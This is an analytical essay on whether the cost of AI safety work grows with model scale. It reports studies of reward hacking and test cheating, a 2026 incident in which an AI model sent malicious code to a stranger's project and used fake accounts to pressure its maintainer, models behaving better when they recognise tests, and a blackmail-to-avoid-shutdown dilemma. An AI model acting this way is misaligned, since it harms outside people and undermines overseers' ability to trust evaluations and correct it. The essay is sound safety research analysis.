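On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in the other subjects. Their answers to ordinary medical questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. When the researchers tried to restore the medical knowledge with further training, filtering was ten times more robust than a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining.

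Filtering takes little compute, and its share of the total could fall as models grow. If the classifier stays the same, labelling a token takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained, while pretraining compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Filtering would then take a tenth as large a share of compute for a model ten times larger.

Removing knowledge from a model mainly hurts people with a legitimate use for it. A model without medical knowledge is little use to a doctor, and much of what a vaccine researcher needs to know could also help someone misuse a virus. A developer might have to offer such users a separate, unfiltered model and protect it by other means.

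Filtering also delays a capability without preventing it. The filtered models still got better at medical prediction as they grew, but more slowly. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000-fold, a developer with 7,000 times the compute used to train the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model could train a filtered model that matched it on medical text. The slowdown grew with scale in these experiments, so the developer would probably need even more compute. But holding the risk fixed requires keeping the model below a fixed level of dangerous ability at any size, and a growing slowdown doesn't guarantee that.

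## Can trends from smaller models be extended to larger ones?

Researchers can extend a trend a short way beyond the models they measured, but a forecast for much larger models can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even if the trend fits the data well. Canale tested a short forecast by leaving the largest Pythia model out of the adversarial-training fit. Both of that model's runs fell within the 95% prediction interval, but the model was only about twice the size of the next largest.

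### When several burdens add up

Keeping a model safe means dealing with many risks, and the burden of each may grow at its own rate. Canale proved that if each one follows a power law and the exponents differ, the local slope of the total can only rise. The local slope is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each risk's share w of the total burden:

slope = Σ wα

As models grow, the risks with the highest exponents take up more of the total and pull the average up. For example, suppose the total burden is the sum of two parts, where n is a model's size relative to the smallest one measured:

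B = 100n^0.5 + n^1.5

| n | True burden | Forecast from n = 1 and n = 10 | Local slope | Share from the steeper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 0.51 | 1% |
| 10 | 348 | 348 | 0.59 | 9% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 34,800 | 4,100 | 1.41 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 14,200 | 1.49 | 99% |

Between n = 1 and n = 10 the slope is about 0.54, so the safety burden seems to shrink relative to n. But at n = 10,000 the true burden is about 70 times the forecast from that slope. The curve is very hard to spot in the small models, because a measurement halfway between n = 1 and n = 10 on a logarithmic scale would be only 2% below the straight line.

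Adding more small models to the fit doesn't remove the problem, because the slope of a least-squares fit is an average of the local slopes within the measured range. It can't exceed the slope at the top of that range, so the forecast is too low for every larger model. A fixed cost, such as writing a set of tests, has the same effect, because it is a power law with an exponent of 0. A similar mistake occurs with ordinary scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size or training data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the constant term can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

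Undetected risks make the underestimate worse if they grow fastest. Canale illustrates this with four invented risks, one of which the developer never detects. A fit to the three detected risks gives an exponent of 0.91, but the exponent for all four eventually approaches 1.30. The rising slope accounts for 0.24 of the difference and the undetected risk for 0.15.

Forecasts from smaller models are instead too high if a risk levels off or disappears in more capable models. Suppose a burden grows as n^1.5 up to n = 10 and then stays flat, as it would for a problem that only has to be solved once. A forecast from the first two sizes gives 1,000,000 at n = 10,000, but the true burden is 32. The theorem also assumes that burdens add up, but training against one unwanted behaviour sometimes reduces another.

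The direction of the local slopes therefore matters as much as the fitted exponent. If the slopes rise, as they seemed to in the Qwen2.5 pilot, an exponent just below the threshold is provisional, while one above it will probably stay there. If the slopes fall, the high exponent is provisional instead.

### The capability measure changes the shape

Whether a burden looks linear or exponential depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose a test score s rises by k points whenever model size N grows tenfold, so that s = k log₁₀ N (leaving out a constant). A power law in size is then exponential in the score:

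B = aN^α = a × 10^(αs/k)

With α = 0.6 and k = 10, every ten points multiplies the burden by four.

Measuring scale by training compute instead of model size halves the exponent if the training data grows in proportion to the model. Compute C then grows as N², so B grows as C^(α/2). Compute therefore rises much faster than size, and according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one training run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

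The table shows the same burden, which is proportional to the number of parameters, on three different axes:

| Capability measure | Change when a model gets 10 times larger | Shape of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 10 | Linear |
| Training compute | × 100 | Square root |
| Test score, with k = 10 | + 10 points | Exponential |

People who disagree about whether safety costs grow linearly or exponentially may therefore be describing the same data. For example, ptd assumes that danger doubles every five points on a capability index, which sounds alarming because it is exponential. If the index rose by ten points for each tenfold increase in model size, the same assumption would mean that danger grows as a power law in size, with an exponent of about 0.6.

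Measuring scale in compute instead of parameters doesn't make safety any easier to fit within a compute budget. If compute grows with the square of the parameter count, an exponent of 1.5 in parameters becomes 0.75 in compute, but the threshold above which safety outgrows the budget also halves, from 2 to 1.

Even parameters can be counted in different ways. Canale's exponent for spam detection falls from 0.60 to 0.45 if the count leaves out embedding parameters, which represent the model's vocabulary and make up a large part of small models. Two influential studies disagreed about how quickly model size should grow with training compute, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced the disagreement mainly to excluding embedding parameters and using small models. Many recent open models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total and active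 counts can differ by a factor of ten or more. With an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold difference in the count changes the forecast burden fourfold.

### Breaks in the trend

Behaviour can also change abruptly, without the warning that a rising slope gives. An early example comes from research on reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its task is scored. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained small agents in four simulated environments with nine flawed scoring rules. As the agents grew more capable, five of the rules led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of these cases the change was sudden.

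In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent's score depended on average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the passengers stuck. The smaller agents' results gave no sign of this change, so Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends can't predict every case of reward hacking.

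Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for trends that bend. It joins several power laws with breaks that can be gradual or sharp. For a rising burden with one break, it can be written as:

B = bN^s × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(fΔ)

The slope is s well below size d and s + Δ well above it. A smaller f makes the break sharper. The worked example above is a special case with a gradual break at n = 100, where the slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

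The formula gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula was best on 14% and 10%. But it can't predict a sharp break far beyond the data. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, performance started improving much faster at about 415 training examples. To forecast the rest of the curve, they needed results from training on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data from 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was.

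Trends can also reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance on six of them improved again in even larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found the opposite on a prompt injection task, where performance improved with model size and then declined. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected larger ones to keep improving.

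More recent results conflict on whether reward hacking increases with capability. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were exceptions to the trend, cheating less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests the model can see with scores on hidden ones, and the gap was smaller for stronger models. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A strong model can close the gap in *SpecBench* by writing better code, but in *ImpossibleBench* greater skill can only help it cheat.

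A steep trend in smaller models can also nearly stop in larger ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate of reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 19.1% at 8 billion. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached about 9% at 32 billion, but the measured rate was 18.3%.

Such irregularities are common in tests of specific abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another. Safety tests also measure specific behaviours, so there is no reason to assume their results scale more regularly.

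### How precise an exponent can be

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a researcher wants to know whether an exponent is 0.9 or 1.1. The 95% interval has to extend less than 0.1 either side of the estimate, or the intervals for the two values would overlap. Canale gives a formula for this half-width, assuming evenly spaced sizes on a logarithmic scale:

half-width = tσ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

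Here m is the number of model sizes and R is the range they cover in powers of ten. σ measures how far the natural logarithm of the burden typically differs from the fitted line, and t is a statistical factor that is larger for fewer sizes (3.2 for five and 2.4 for eight). In the spam data σ was 0.59, so burdens typically differed from the line by a factor of about 1.8.

| Design | Half-width if σ = 0.59 | Largest σ that gives a half-width of 0.1 |
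|---|---|---|
| 5 sizes over a 100-fold range | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 7 sizes over a 100-fold range | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 8 sizes over a 160-fold range | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With as much scatter as the spam data, none of these designs would come close to a margin of error of 0.1. With seven sizes, the interval around an estimate of 0.9 would run from 0.53 to 1.27. Reaching 0.1 would take about 76 sizes over a 100-fold range, far more than any model family has, or eight sizes over a range of about six million-fold. Repeating the training is more practical. If all the scatter came from differences between runs, about ten runs at each of the eight sizes in the last row would be enough.

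A single unusual run at the top of the range can badly distort the fitted slope. With one run at 72 billion parameters, the exponent for sycophancy from 7 billion upwards was 1.22, but two more runs brought it down to 0.93. Points at either end of the range influence a slope the most, and the largest models are the most expensive to train repeatedly.

A small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the prediction the further the trend is extended. A model with a trillion parameters would be nearly 400 times larger than the largest in the spam analysis. With an interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent in that analysis, the trillion-parameter model's burden would be between 12 and 100 times that of the largest model tested, even if the power law held perfectly.

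The training settings can also bias the exponent. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small models are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 16 settings per model size was not enough to produce a reliable scaling law, and an accurate one required 256. After this tuning, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters gave good forecasts up to 268 million, but forecasts for much larger models varied widely between samples.

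These experiments measured pretraining, but the same problem could affect safety training. Using the same recipe for every model size simplifies comparisons, but that recipe may suit large models better than small ones. The small models would then need more training than they would with a recipe suited to them, which would make the estimated exponent too low.

The fitting procedure adds further uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that several sets of constants can fit the same data equally well, and that the software's search method then determines which set researchers report. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to reproduce their fits.

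### Forecasting while methods change

Developers will probably change their defence methods before they build the models in the forecast. With an exponent of 0.6, a 29-fold reduction like the one in Anthropic's newest classifiers would offset the extra burden of a model about 270 times larger. A new method can also change the exponent, as staged safety training may have done for the Qwen3 models.

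Data from successive commercial models mix the effects of size and method. Suppose the burden grows in proportion to model size under any one method, but each tenfold increase in size comes with a new method that cuts the burden to a fifth of what the old method would require. The observed burden then doubles with each tenfold increase in size, which gives an exponent of about 0.3. Extending that trend assumes that researchers will keep finding equally large improvements at the same pace. If they stop, the exponent returns to 1, and the next tenfold increase in size raises the burden tenfold.

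## Do these measurements track the safety that matters?

Jailbreak measurements are good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about other ways a capable model could cause a catastrophe. Misuse is itself a serious risk, and jailbreaks are unusually easy to study. The basic question, whether the attacker got the forbidden help, is clear, even though scoring methods disagree about some answers. Attackers have real motives to try hard, such as prize money in competitions. A jailbreak that works in a test would also work in real use, so testers don't have to invent a realistic scenario.

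Even so, causing a catastrophe takes more than a jailbreak. The model's answer has to be correct, and the attacker needs the skill and materials to act on it. The attack success rate can also fall without reducing the risk much. Halving the success rate per attempt doubles the average number of attempts an attacker needs, but it stops only attackers who give up before they succeed.

### Refusing, resisting and behaving well

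Refusing forbidden requests, ignoring instructions hidden in a web page and having no harmful aims are different properties. A model could refuse every dangerous question from its users and still follow instructions in a malicious email. It could also refuse the questions, ignore the email and still cause harm during an ordinary task.

The cost of achieving each property may therefore grow at its own rate. As models grow, one flaw can become less common while a closely related one becomes more common. Canale cites results for Qwen2.5 models that process images, at 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model's rate of language shortcuts (answering from the wording instead of the picture) was 4.7%, compared with 27.5% for the smaller model. But its rate of visual sycophancy (siding with the user against the picture) was 95.3%, compared with 72.4%.

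An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can cause harm without an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with some safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Yet the same model had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

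The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated challenges of this kind, and published its findings that October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for stopping in other runs |
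|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05% on OpenAI's direct prompt injections would have been no guide to the 7% here.

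Asking a model about its intentions also doesn't reliably show how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the notes also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question's wording, because only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

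Canale's exponent of 0.48 for risky dispositions comes from two-choice questions, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of changing what a model does during a long task.

### A target that tightens as models improve

If each failure can do more harm as models improve, the target has to tighten, and the effect on the requirement curve depends on how much extra work a stricter target takes. One simple assumption is:

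B = aN^α ε^−γ

Here ε is the tolerated failure rate, and γ sets how fast the burden grows as that rate falls. If the damage per failure grows as N^δ, then for a fixed number of attacks or tasks, ε has to fall as N^−δ to keep expected harm constant. The burden then grows as N^(α + γδ).

With α = 0.6, as in Canale's spam analysis, and hypothetical values of γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the exponent becomes 1.1. A model ten times larger would then need about 13 times the safety work instead of four times, and safety's share of a proportional budget would grow instead of shrinking. Canale's analysis doesn't measure γ or δ, but at this α, safety's share would grow for any pair whose product is above 0.4.

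A target can also be too loose from the start. Canale's targets for adversarial training and risky dispositions allowed failure rates of 10% and 5%. For an action that could kill millions of people, even one in a million might be too high. With γ at 0.5, going from 10% to one in a million would multiply the burden by about 300 at every model size, raising the whole curve without making it steeper.

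### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

A model can score better on some safety tests just by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, examined 26 chatbots. It combined their results on 12 capability tests into one score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between chatbots as possible. It then checked whether the chatbots ranked in the same order on safety tests.

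Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had rank correlations of 79% and 62% with general capability, while capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. People prefer assistants that give better answers, so a company could improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low, but caution that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

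If more capable models score better on a safety test, larger models start closer to a target set on it, and the burden of reaching that target appears to fall with size. Something like this happened with Canale's truthfulness test. The reduction is real for false answers, but it wouldn't carry over to a risk that capability doesn't reduce.

Whether jailbreak tests mainly measure capability depends on the attacker. Capability predicted robustness well when Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers, but the correlation was about 0.31 against the people in the public competition, which Ren and colleagues would probably call low. The jailbreak scores in *aiXamine* followed no common pattern with model size, which also suggests that these tests measure more than capability.

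### Testers who fall behind

The measured burden will be too low if testers find a shrinking share of the failures in stronger models. Suppose the number of failures doubles each time a model gets ten times larger, but the same tester finds half as large a share of them:

| Relative model size | All failures | Failures found and corrected | Share of all failures corrected | Share of known failures corrected after an audit |
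|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 57% |
| 100 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 33% |

The tester finds 80 failures every time, so the measured exponent is zero, while the true number of failures grows with an exponent of about 0.3. The number of failures the tester misses increases from 20 to 320.

Canale distinguishes three measures of alignment, which differ in this example. Observed alignment is the share of known failures that the developer has corrected, which is 100% at every size here. True alignment also counts the hidden failures. Audited alignment falls between the two because it counts only the hidden failures that a further check finds, which is half of them in the table. Canale proves that an audit with no false alarms never makes a model look worse than it is, so a good audit result is only an upper limit on true alignment. In practice, false alarms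 do occur, as the comparison of jailbreak scoring methods showed.

Developers could estimate the share of failures they miss by planting known ones in a model and checking how many the testers find. This gives only a rough correction, because planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Developers can also fail to remove a problem when they don't know where it is, as happened with the backdoor that survived most of Canale's blind training runs.

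The evidence is mixed on whether models get harder to oversee as they become more capable. Canale cites one study in which oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between the model and its overseer grew. In another study, which used a lie detector to oversee Llama 3 models, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. That detector caught 99% of lies, and the trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80%. Larger models may be no harder to oversee if the tools for checking them are good enough.

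### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it misbehaves at a rate r when it suspects nothing, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one with probability q, the measured rate is:

(1 − q)r

If r is 20%, raising q from zero to 90% cuts the measured rate from 20% to 2%, even though the model is no safer in real use. A developer who tracked only the test result would conclude that the problem had become much easier to fix.

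Test recognition could explain some of the improvement in newer Claude models. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated challenges. Later Claude models attacked far less but mentioned this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the drop.

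A model can also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be in a real challenge. But Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated during the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

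Studies of open models conflict on whether test recognition grows steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no simple power law within families. It measured how well a model's internal activity could be used to detect whether the model was processing a test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it peaked at 3 billion parameters and was lowest at 7 billion.

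Training seems to affect test recognition more than size does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which used the same kind of scale, recognition scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17, and the top of that range is as much as a more than hundredfold increase in size would add. The best open model scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819. If training also matters more than size in frontier models, test recognition could jump whenever a developer changes how it trains them, and researchers couldn't remove the bias by subtracting a smooth trend with size.

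### Training to the test

Developers can also make a test less informative by training on examples that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail problem had appeared in Claude 4, whose safety training was almost entirely ordinary chats. That training still worked for chat, but it left gaps once the model could act with tools, so the new ability created new safety work.

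Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases so similar to the test didn't improve the results of separate automated audits. The researchers call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

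Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test with 1/28 as much data. That model also did better on a separate alignment assessment.

A burden measured on the original test would therefore make the first method look as if it worked but needed a lot of data, when even unlimited training of that kind might not reach a target set on the audits. It would also overstate the minimum work needed, since a better method took far less data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

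Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. There, the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix, so a measured burden means more than it does for a model's general aims. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

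### When limited capability keeps risk low

A model may have a good safety record only because it couldn't do much harm. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery in the institute's simulations, but its main stated reason was practical obstacles. Its more capable successors attempted one in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability partly explains the rise.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently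 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If limited capability explains the low risk, the safety work done so far isn't a good guide to what later models will need. A developer could spend the same share of its budget on safety for years without a catastrophe, then find that share is too small for a model able to cause one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale.

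This protection may already be weakening in at least one area. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
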